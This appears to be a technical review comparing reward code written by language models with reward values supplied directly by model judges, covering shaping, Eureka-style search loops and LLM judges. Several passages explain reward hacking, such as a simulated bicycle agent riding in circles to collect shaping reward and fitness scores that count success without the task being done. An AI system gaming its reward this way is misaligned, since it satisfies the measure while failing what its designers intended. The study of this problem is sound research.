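# Explicit and Implicit Rewards from Language Models: Reward Code Compared with Directly Supplied Reward Values

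## What a reward function does and two ways a language model can provide one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent does. People have mostly written reward functions by hand, which is hard to do well.

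Large language models can now provide rewards in two ways. A model can write a program that computes the reward and then runs without the model. Researchers call this an explicit reward. Or the model can judge what the agent did and supply the reward values itself, which is called an implicit reward. The choice affects cost and speed, but most of the debate is about oversight, because reward functions often contain mistakes that somebody has to find, and a program looks easier to check than a judgement.

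### Rewards, returns and policies

At every step the agent is in some state, written s, and picks an action a. The environment answers with a new state s′ and a reward r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible, and the return at step t is a weighted sum of all the rewards from then on:

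Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

One example is DoorKey, a small puzzle in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for testing learning agents. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. It can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, or toggle the object in front of it, which opens the door. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares and cannot see through walls or closed doors. According to Farama's official documentation page, *Door Key*, the agent earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the green square and 0 for failing. The default limit on the eight-by-eight grid is 640 steps, so an agent that arrives on its 20th step gets 0.97 and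 one that arrives on its 600th gets about 0.16.

DoorKey rewards nothing else, not even picking up the key or opening the door. A reward that arrives only at rare events, such as success, is called sparse. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because training makes an action more likely when a better return than usual follows it. If the agent never reaches the green square, every action leads to the same zero return, and training has no basis for favoring one over another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They trained agents for 3,000 attempts, or episodes, with a standard algorithm called PPO. Over the last 100 episodes, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a five-by-five grid but 2.3% of the time on an eight-by-eight grid with the same rules and reward.

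The usual remedy is reward shaping, or adding intermediate rewards to make the task easier to learn. In DoorKey, a designer might add a small bonus for picking up the key and another for opening the door. Shaping can also turn a sparse reward into a dense one by rewarding the agent at most steps, for example each time it moves a square closer to the goal. Wang and colleagues' agents solved the larger grid every time when trained with bonuses that people had written and tuned.

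### When extra reward changes the task

Shaping can also change which behaviour is best. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published experiments in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle problem to a short row of positions. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for every step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than the 100 at the goal.

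This is reward hacking, in which the agent raises the reward the designer measures but fails at what the designer intended. The intended reward is the one that would capture exactly what the designer wants. Unusually, DoorKey's intended reward is more or less available, since the environment can check whether the agent stands on the green square. Nobody has a formula for "ride smoothly" or "fold the shirt neatly", so any reward the designer writes for these tasks only approximates the intended one.

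For shaping there is a known way to stay safe. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked it out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), the paper that Klassen's slides explain. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough estimate of how promising the state is. Then, for a move from s to s′, add only

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding a reward of this form doesn't change the set of best policies. In Klassen's row, the potential rises by 3 per position, so the added reward is 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. These cancel over the loop, leaving a total reward of −2, the same as with no added reward.

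The proof uses Q(s, a), the best return the agent can get if it takes action a in state s. Substituting F into the equations that define Q shows that the corresponding value in the shaped task is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

In DoorKey the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent holds the key, 0.45 once the door is open, and 0 again when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.198 for picking up the key, loses 0.002 on each further step before the door opens, and loses 0.45 when the episode ends after the door has been opened. Potential-based shaping gives the agent an early signal, but the discounted shaping rewards sum to zero whichever route it takes. An ordinary bonus is not subtracted later, so it increases the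 agent's total reward.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how soon training finds it. Shaping of this form also preserves any faults in the original reward, so it does not help a designer whose original reward was wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any other addition can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless.) Wang and colleagues used reward programs that do not keep to this form, and they state that these programs lack the guarantee. Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it in a loop, but the bonus can still change which runs have the highest total reward.

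### The same task, scored by a program and by a judge

Here is a small Python reward program for DoorKey that fits the interface Wang and colleagues use. The sizes of its two bonuses come from a program that Claude Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic, wrote in one of their runs. Haiku's program had several more terms.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
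    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("key"):
        reward, state["key"] = reward + 0.2, True
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and not state.get("door"):
        reward, state["door"] = reward + 0.25, True
    return reward, state
```

The training software calls this function after every step. The value `reward` starts as the environment's own reward, which is nearly always zero. The `info` record holds facts from the environment, such as what the agent is carrying. The `state` record, which is different from the state s above, stores information for one episode so that the agent receives each bonus only once. An agent that earns every bonus and reaches the goal on its 20th step receives 0.97 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.42 before discounting. An agent that opens the door and then wanders until time runs out still receives 0.45.

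The alternative is to ask a model. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, did this on the same eight-by-eight grid with LLaMA 3.2, an open model from Meta. After each action their software put the new state into words and asked the model to rate it from 0 to 10. A prompt along the lines they describe might read:

> You are an agent in a grid world. Your mission is to use the key to open the door and then get to the goal. You now see a wall, a yellow key and a locked yellow door in front of you. On a scale from 0 to 10, how much does this new state help you to complete your mission? Answer with a single number.

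A model in this role is called a judge. If it answers 7, the software multiplies the 7 by a fixed weight and adds the result to the reward for that step. Quadros and colleagues also added a bonus for unfamiliar states, which came from a separate network. They stored each prompt with its answer so that a repeated description did not require another call to the model.

Both kinds of reward depend on software that a person wrote beforehand. The program can reward picking up the key only because the environment provides data on what the agent is carrying, and the judge can take the key into account only because code turned a grid of numbers into the words "a yellow key". Neither reward can depend on information that this software leaves out.

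Both kinds of reward can also take the potential-based form. A designer could treat the judge's stored score as Φ and reward the agent with the discounted change in score from one step to the next, and the 1999 guarantee would apply. Quadros and colleagues add the score itself, so their reward, like the six lines of Python, lacks that guarantee.

### Definitions, and a clash of terms

This report uses the terms "explicit" and "implicit" as *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines them. A language model serving as an explicit reward model writes executable code that specifies how to calculate the reward. Well-known examples are Text2Reward, which writes dense reward code from a task description, and Eureka, which also revises its code based on training results. A language model serving as an implicit reward model provides the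 reward values directly, based on its understanding of the goal and what it observes.

The implicit category is the looser of the two. It includes judges like the one above, and vision-language models, which take in images together with text, when they score how closely a picture of the scene matches a written goal. Cao and colleagues also include a system in which a vision-language model only compares pieces of behaviour, and a separate neural network learns from those comparisons to give the rewards. Using this preference-trained reward network is quite different from asking a model for a number, but it counts as implicit because nobody has written down a formula for the reward.

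Readers who know how developers tune chatbots will have met "implicit reward model" in a different sense. In preference tuning, developers train a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, use the term for a reward that a model's own probabilities define. For a prompt x and a response y it is

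r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)],

where π is the model after tuning, π₀ is normally the same model before tuning, and β is a positive constant. If tuning has doubled the probability of a response, the reward of that response is β ln 2, or about 0.69β. Nobody asks the model for an opinion at any point.

In that literature, an "explicit" reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Razin and colleagues include a variant in which a model is asked whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" is used as the reward. They would therefore call a model that is asked for a verdict explicit, while Cao and colleagues would call it implicit. Razin and colleagues report that implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones because they rely more on the particular words in a response. This finding compares two ways of getting a score from a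 neural network, so it isn't evidence that reward code works better than a language model judge.

### Three questions that sort the cases

Because the labels cover such a mixture of systems, it is often more useful to ask whether training calls the language model, whether a person can read the scoring rule, and whether a person can change one part of the rule without changing the rest.

| Source of the reward | Does training call the model? | Can a person read the rule? | Can a person change one part alone? |
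| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program written by a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompted judge | Yes, at least once for each new description | The prompt, but not how the model gets from it to a number | No, since new wording can shift any score |
| Judge with a rubric (written criteria for scoring) | Yes | The criteria, but not how the model applies them | The text of one criterion, though other scores may move with it |
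| Preference-trained reward network | For the comparisons only; the network then gives the rewards | No | No, a change takes new comparisons or new training |

Whether training calls the model mostly affects cost. Three thousand DoorKey episodes of up to 640 steps can require up to 1.9 million rewards. The program computes them all without calling the model that wrote it again, while a judge without stored answers would need a call for each one.

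Rewards vary in how readable they are. Six lines of code about a key and a door are easy to follow. A person can read every line of a long program with a dozen weighted terms but may still be unable to predict what an agent will do with it. Stored judge scores are partly readable, since anyone can look through the whole list of descriptions and numbers but may not find a rule in it.

Someone who changes one part of the reward code, for example by raising the door bonus from 0.25 to 0.5, can be certain that the key bonus is still 0.2. But the agent learns from the sum of the parts, so the change may also affect behaviour unrelated to the door. Control over the reward function therefore does not by itself give control over the resulting policy.

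Some systems combine both methods. For example, a program may compute three reward terms by formula and call a judge for a fourth. In that case, it makes more sense to ask the questions about each term separately than to choose one label for the whole system.

### The claim for code

Cao and colleagues hold that explicit code, compared with directly supplied values, "transparently reflects the reasoning and logical process of LLMs", so people can read, evaluate and improve it. Cai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks*, adopt the same division and say that reward programs have transparent logic that a human can inspect or debug. They add that training with these programs needs no repeated calls to the language model. *GRACE* (2025), which describes a method for inferring reward code from expert demonstrations,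 goes further and calls such code "inherently interpretable and verifiable".

The survey contains a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. When Cao and colleagues first set out their categories, they write only that the code makes the calculation of the reward transparent. That is close to true by definition, since the code is the calculation. The stronger version comes later and is about the model's reasoning, which is separate from the calculation. The DoorKey program shows that opening the door is worth 0.25, but not why the model chose 0.25 over 0.5, or whether it had considered what an agent might do after collecting the bonus.

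The practical half of the claim, that people can evaluate and improve the code, does not follow from readability alone either. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent survey, sets three conditions for turning a verbal description into a reward program: the program must compile, run, and accurately reflect what the description meant. A computer can quickly check the first two, but a human reader would have to check the third. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle suggests that this is not easy, because the rule that led it to ride in circles was very easy to read. The following sections test the claim one premise at a time, starting with how the code is written.

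## How a language model writes and improves reward code

Three systems from 2023 established the basic approaches to reward code, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. In Language to Rewards, the model sets the parameters of a reward that people have already designed. In Text2Reward, it writes the whole reward program. Eureka also trains an agent on each program the model writes and gives the model the results so it can try again.

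### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote the reward terms themselves and had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, choose the numbers. Every reward in their system has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from the target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ converts this difference into a penalty, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. For the height of the robot's body, r is the actual height minus the target height. With a target of 0.5 metres and a weight of 2, a body height of 0.3 metres reduces the reward by 0.4 at every step. GPT-4 picks the terms, weights and targets, but it can't create new terms.

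The language model first completes an English template that describes the motion, then turns that description into function calls that set the numbers in the reward. When Yu and colleagues left out the description and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the robot's hand to the handle.

This system uses a planner instead of training a policy. At every control step, the planner simulates short sequences of actions, carries out the start of the best one and plans again, so a user sees the effect of a new reward immediately. Across 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand, the system reliably completed about 90%. An alternative in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills completed 50%.

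The drawback is that the reward can express only what the terms allow. Yu and colleagues note that their design could not express rewards that change over time, and each new type of robot needed a new template. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) later used a similar template for a simulated humanoid that had to run, this time to train a policy. In one example, the model's output specified a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target. The policy trained with these sensible-sounding values did no better than one trained on the task score alone.

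### Writing the whole program

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, dropped the fixed terms. They gave GPT-4 a description of the environment in the form of Python classes, which tell the model what quantities exist and what they are called. A few lines of it, with shorter comments, look like this:

```python
class PandaRobot:
    self.ee_pose : ObjectPose            # where the gripper is
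    self.gripper_openness : float        # from 0 to 1
    def check_grasp(self, obj) -> bool   # is the robot holding obj?
```

An expert writes this description once per environment. The prompt also lists useful functions and the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty for large movements. In one variant, Xie and colleagues add a worked example, which software picks from a library by finding the instruction most similar to the new one. They then run the program GPT-4 has written and send any error message back to GPT-4 until the code works. In their tests, this cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero.

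One task is to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal position. The reward that GPT-4 wrote without a worked example comes to

r = −0.3 d₁ − 0.5 d₂ ± 0.2 − 0.01 ‖a‖²,

where d₁ is the distance from gripper to cube and d₂ the distance from cube to goal, both in metres. The sign before 0.2 is plus while the robot holds the cube and minus while it doesn't. Getting a grip is therefore worth 0.4 per step, as much as bringing the cube 80 centimetres closer to the goal. The last term discourages large actions. This is a dense reward, since every small movement changes it.

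With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 tended to write rewards in stages, so that the robot was rewarded for placing the cube only after grasping it. Staged rewards usually trained better policies than rewards that simply summed all the terms. An example that poorly matched the task could lead GPT-4 to leave out a term the task needed.

Xie and colleagues compared their generated reward code with rewards that experts had tuned for 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, the generated code did about as well or better, measured by final success rate and speed of learning. They had tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, which if anything put the generated ones at a disadvantage. However, the generated code did not always reward the same behavior as the expert rewards. On a door-opening task, it left out the experts' last stage, which was to hold the door steady, and this made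 learning easier for the policy.

The researchers also tried six locomotion behaviours, including a backflip for a one-legged robot. No expert reward existed for these, so they watched 100 attempts at each and agreed on which had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%. Users could also watch the trained robot and ask for changes in plain language.

### Eureka's loop

Text2Reward relies on a person to notice that a reward has failed. Ma and colleagues automated that step in Eureka. One run goes as follows.

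1. **Inputs.** A script takes the source code of the environment and keeps the part that defines what the agent observes, without any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, general formatting tips and a task description, which can be as short as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible".
2. **Sampling.** GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of each other. Some will not run, but even if half of all programs failed, the chance of all 16 failing would be 1 in 65,536.
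3. **Training.** Each working program trains its own policy from scratch with PPO, the same algorithm as in the DoorKey experiments.
4. **Scoring.** A separate function F, which people supply, measures how well each policy does the task. This is the fitness score. The search can't compare programs by the rewards they pay out, because a program can pay out any numbers it likes.
5. **Reflection.** Software writes a short report on the best program of the round, listing the value of every reward component and of F at regular points during training. Rules of thumb accompany it: rewrite everything if success stays near zero, rework a component whose value hardly moves, and rescale one that dwarfs the others.
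6. **Next round.** GPT-4 reads the program and the report and writes 16 new programs. Older rounds drop out of the prompt.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the program with the highest fitness score. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. The goal is to find the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R and F is the fitness score.

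The best program from each round goes into the next prompt, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The search can therefore move away from a good reward, although it always keeps a record of it.

### One round on a robot hand

The paper includes a full example for the Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first program had a single term for how close the object was to the target. According to the report, its average value rose from 0.03 to 0.31 between the first two checkpoints and then hardly moved. The fitness score, which counts consecutive successes, kept climbing and peaked at 9.29. GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and added a penalty that was supposed to discourage fast spinning. The new program does the following (some names are shorter and the bookkeeping is gone, but the arithmetic is the same):

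```python
def compute_reward(object_rot, goal_rot, object_angvel):
    match = torch.sum(object_rot * goal_rot, dim=1)
    rot_diff = torch.abs(match - 1) / 2
    rotation_reward = torch.exp(-20 * rot_diff)
    rotation_temp = 20.0

    speed = torch.norm(object_angvel, dim=1)
    too_fast = torch.exp(-10.0 * (speed - 5.0))
    penalty = torch.where(speed > 5.0, too_fast, torch.zeros_like(speed))

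    return rotation_reward - penalty
```

The two orientations are quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe a rotation. `match` is 1 when they are identical, which makes `rot_diff` 0 and the rotation reward 1. The reward is about 0.71 when the object is 30 degrees off and about 0.05 at 90 degrees, and the number 20 controls how steeply it falls. Both terms have the same weight, so a full penalty cancels the reward for a perfect orientation.

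The penalty in GPT-4's code does not work as intended. It applies above a speed of 5 but shrinks exponentially as the speed grows, from about 0.90 at 5.01 to 0.007 at 5.5 and almost zero at 6. The code therefore penalizes the agent far more when the object spins just over the limit than when it spins wildly.

The code also has two smaller faults. First, `rotation_temp` appears to set the steepness, but no other line uses it, so changing it from 20 to 30 would have no effect. Second, a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the formula gives 1 for one and almost 0 for the other.

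Even so, the best fitness score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the penalty. Ma and colleagues train each candidate only once during the search and keep the best of 16, so a lucky training run can determine which one they keep.

### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

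The 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, and 24 out of 29 is 83%. The 52% comes from a normalised score,

(Eureka − sparse) ÷ |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training on the fitness score directly. A value of 1 means that Eureka equalled the human reward. Before averaging, the authors limited each task's value to between 0 and 3, because a few were extreme. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. The limit keeps such outliers from inflating the average, but it also hides how bad a very bad result was.

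It isn't clear whether the comparison favours Eureka or the human-written rewards. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but Eureka could try hundreds of programs and keep the one with the highest fitness score, which was also the score used for the comparison. The people who wrote the original rewards may also have cared about things the score didn't measure.

A later comparison, in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to Eureka. It ran Eureka with the open model DeepSeek-V3 and gave every automated method the same number of training runs. On the Dexterity tasks, Eureka's average success rate was 46.6%, against 45.9% for the human-written rewards. On the Isaac tasks it kept a clear lead, with a normalised score of 1.61. Eureka's advantage over people therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model, the tasks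 and the amount of search.

Ma and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed. When the report contained only the fitness score, without the separate components, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the harder tasks. This is fairly good evidence that splitting a reward into named components helps the model revise it. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than a single round of 32.

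The second test is weaker than it looks because it fixes the number of programs but not the amount of computation. Prompts in the second round are longer because they include an old program and its report. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) studies this kind of search more generally and finds that independent sampling can often match it with a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that models process. But when each program needs its own training run, processing tokens may not take most of the computation.

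In a pen-spinning demonstration, Eureka wrote a reward for turning a pen to random orientations. A policy controlling a simulated hand first trained on that task, then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Policies trained in only one of the two stages did not complete a single full cycle.

### Named variables and many training runs

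Eureka's program for the hand begins with `object_rot`, the exact orientation of the object, which a simulator provides directly. When Yu and colleagues moved to a real robot, they needed an object detector, a depth camera and a printed marker on the table to estimate positions that their reward code had read from the simulator. OCALM, a system from 2024, has the model write rewards in terms of named objects and the relations between them. That suits settings such as video games, where software can first turn the screen into a list of objects.

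Eureka also needs a fast simulator. Isaac Gym runs many copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor, and one search of up to 80 training runs took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end chips. Xie and colleagues used slower simulators, in which training one policy took between half an hour and ten hours. At ten hours each, 80 runs one after the other would take about a month. The search would be even slower on a physical robot, and many early policies would be unsafe to try.

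Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which writes one program at a time and skips training if the program fails a quick test. The test uses successful and failed episodes recorded from earlier policies. CARD computes the average reward per step that the new program would have given in each episode. Ideally, every successful episode has a higher average than every failed one. In practice, the program passes if enough of these comparisons come out right.

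The test averages rewards per step because a successful episode usually ends early. If it added them up instead, a robot that hovered near the goal until time ran out could score higher than one that completed the task.

CARD makes two revisions after its first attempt, so it needs at most three training runs. Sun and colleagues report that it matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. They also measured what each method consumed and how often its code failed to run:

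| Method | Tokens per task | Programs that failed to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language to Rewards | 2,311 | 6% |
| Text2Reward, without feedback | 1,724 | 48% |
| Eureka | 662,883 | 17% |
| CARD | 14,182 | 12% |

Language to Rewards has the fewest failures because the model only fills in numbers. Text2Reward's 48% failure rate is far above the 10% that Xie and colleagues reported before error correction. Sun and colleagues, who used a later version of GPT-4, attribute the failures to undefined variables and code that did not follow the required format.

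A third revision improved results on some hard tasks but made them considerably worse on two others. CARD's test covers only behaviour that some earlier policy has already shown, so a reward can rank all of the old episodes correctly and still give a high value to unwanted behaviour that no policy has shown yet.

Yang and colleagues argue that Eureka wastes effort by training a policy on all 16 programs in a round, many of which are redundant or unworkable. Their method compares the programs' components by text and by meaning, and drops programs whose components are the same as another's. The language model still proposes the components but no longer sets their weights. The method sets those with Bayesian optimisation, a standard numerical search that uses the results so far to choose the next values to try.

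They found that Eureka's results got worse during the search in 23% of Isaac tasks (presumably counting repeated searches, since there are only nine tasks). In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the numbers and kept the same components. Sometimes it alternated between the same few settings without improving the results. When an optimiser set the numbers instead, the rate of such setbacks fell to 1%.

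Across three benchmarks, the method needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka, with about 72% on the Dexterity tasks and 33% on ManiSkill2, a set of manipulation tasks. With equal numbers of training runs, its rewards reached 67.5% success on Dexterity, compared with 46.6% for Eureka. This is consistent with the hand example, where GPT-4 had a reasonable idea for a new term but got the formula wrong, although an optimiser that only adjusts weights would not have fixed that formula either.

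*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) traces the same instability to a different cause. Eureka rewrites the whole program each round, so it can lose a good component along with a bad one. MLREF instead keeps a pool of named components, each with a description of its purpose. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a component, and the reward is a weighted sum of those in use. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best result so far, the system returns to the previous pool.

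MLREF weights each reward component based partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the component correlated with task performance during training. Across 17 tasks, MLREF outperformed earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. A stable set of named components may also be easier for people to follow from round to round than a program that changes throughout.

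Later systems still use Eureka's basic method. *R^2E* (October 2026) divides the writing among several roles for the model but still generates 16 programs in each of five rounds. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that move among people, first ranks its candidates with a correlation score that takes little compute, and trains policies only in later stages.

### The fitness score is also a specification

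Even with these changes, somebody still has to define success. Eureka uses a fitness score to choose which reward program to keep, so the search can discard any quality the score doesn't measure. For the running humanoid, the score is the distance gained. Suppose one program penalises jerky movement and another does not. If the penalty slows the humanoid at all, the first program loses. When Ma and colleagues had a person guide the revisions instead, most viewers preferred the resulting gait, although it was a little slower.

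The scores in the paper's appendix are short, mostly a single line, and some measure their tasks only loosely. One Dexterity task asks two hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but its score counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. By this measure, the success rate was 11% with a human reward and 91% with Eureka's version after one round of revision.

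Two of the door tasks look inconsistent. The descriptions of DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward both ask for an open door to be closed, but one task's score requires the distance between the door handles to be above 0.5 and the other's requires it to be below 0.5. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the language model was given one goal while the search selected for another, and even a readable reward program would not have revealed the mismatch.

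For many tasks, a rough score is still much easier to write than a good reward. Testing whether a cabinet is open takes one line of code, and people can check that line. But training directly on such a score rarely works. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it gave a success rate of 5.4% on the Dexterity tasks. The loop is useful mainly because it turns a goal that people can already test for into a reward that an agent can learn from. It helps much less with a goal like "fold the shirt neatly", which nobody has a test for.

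CARD does not use a numerical fitness score, but it still needs a success condition, because its ranking test depends on knowing which recorded episodes succeeded. In MLREF the performance measure has even more influence, because it affects the weights inside the reward as well as the choice of components. Checking a reward from any of these systems therefore requires reading both the program and the human-written measure used to select it.

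## How a model supplies reward values directly

A model can judge an agent's behaviour against a goal that nobody can write a test for, such as "negotiate considerately". Researchers have turned such judgements into rewards by asking the model for a verdict, measuring how well an image matches a sentence, or asking the model which of two situations is better and training a small network on the answers.

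### Asking for a verdict

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to reward agents in simple games. In one of them, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent is the second player and has to learn which offers a particular user would reject.

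The prompt joins four pieces of text. With invented details, they might be:

1. The task: "Player 1 proposes a split of some money. Player 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything."
2. The user's objective, given here through an example: "Player 1 offered $20 out of $100. Player 2 rejected. Is this what the user wants? Yes, because the share was too small."
3. What happened in the episode: "Player 1 offered $15 out of $80. Player 2 accepted."
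4. The question: "Is this what the user wants?"

Software written for each game produces the third piece from the game's record. Other software then searches GPT-3's answer for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode. The prompt never states the user's rule, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money, so GPT-3 has to infer it from the example.

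The second set of games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which two players each choose one of two actions. The model was asked, without examples, which outcomes satisfied a well-known idea, such as the greatest total welfare. In the third setting, a game called DealOrNoDeal, an agent called Alice bargains with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. Alice had to learn a negotiating style, which the prompt illustrated with three sample negotiations and short explanations.

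Kwon and colleagues scored the results with a formula for each objective, which they did not use in training. They measured how often the rewards agreed with the formula and how often the trained agents' behavior satisfied it. The baseline was a small network trained on the same examples given to GPT-3. In the two-action games, which had no examples, the baseline was GPT-3 without a stated objective.

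| Game | Correct rewards, baseline | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-action games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the two-action games, an answer scored zero if it included any wrong outcome, but the agent needed to learn only one right outcome. Rewards that were 61% accurate could therefore produce agents that were 88% accurate.

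GPT-3's advantage came largely from its ability to use explanations. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game and no explanation, the small network did about as well as GPT-3. With one example and a sentence of explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the network, which could not process the sentence, did not. Without the explanation, the accuracy of GPT-3's rewards fell by an average of 32 points. In DealOrNoDeal, the network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3.

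Rewards can be mostly correct and still train a poor agent, as one of the bargaining styles shows. Kwon and colleagues called Alice versatile if she never made the same proposal twice. The baseline network matched GPT-3's accuracy on this style by answering "No" 96% of the time, since most of the negotiations were not versatile. But rewards that are almost always 0 are as hard to learn from as DoorKey's, and agents trained on the network's rewards did much worse than those trained on GPT-3's.

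A few lines of code could check for versatility and most of the other objectives, and the judge couldn't have been scored without such a check. These results are therefore weak evidence about goals that nobody can write down. A pilot study came closer to testing such goals. Ten people each picked a style, including ones of their own such as "polite", and labelled three negotiations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the resulting agents an average of 3.7 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the opposite labels. This suggests that the examples steered the agents, although agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline.

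Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the "stubborn" style. GPT-3's accuracy was 97% with the original prompt and averaged 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward". Accuracy averaged 79% when they changed the explanations or left them out.

### Direct scoring of a language model's answers

Kwon and colleagues considered yes-or-no rewards a limitation and suggested using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers. Direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) does roughly this to train an agent that is itself a language model. The agent's behaviour is a written response, such as a summary of an article.

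Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, who introduced the direct version, ask a second model to rate each response from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, they read off the probability of every rating and compute the average:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10).

If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. A slightly better response might score 7.3, a difference that whole-number ratings would not show. The reward is this score rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

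RLAIF more commonly trains a reward network on a model's comparisons of responses. As the agent changes during training, its responses become less like those the network learned from, and the network's rewards can become less reliable. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires a call to the judge model for every response. Developers can also give the judge a rubric, which lets readers see the criteria it was given, but the score still goes directly to the training algorithm.

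### Matching an image to a sentence

Robots and video games produce images, and turning images into text for a judge takes extra software. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, can avoid this step. One part of CLIP turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for text. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the embeddings of a matching pair point in similar directions.

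The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar their directions are. For an image embedding s and a goal embedding g, it is

cos(s, g) = (s · g) ÷ (‖s‖ ‖g‖),

where s · g multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖s‖ is the length of s. With only three numbers each, s = (2, 1, 2) and g = (1, 2, 2) give 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89. The maximum is 1.

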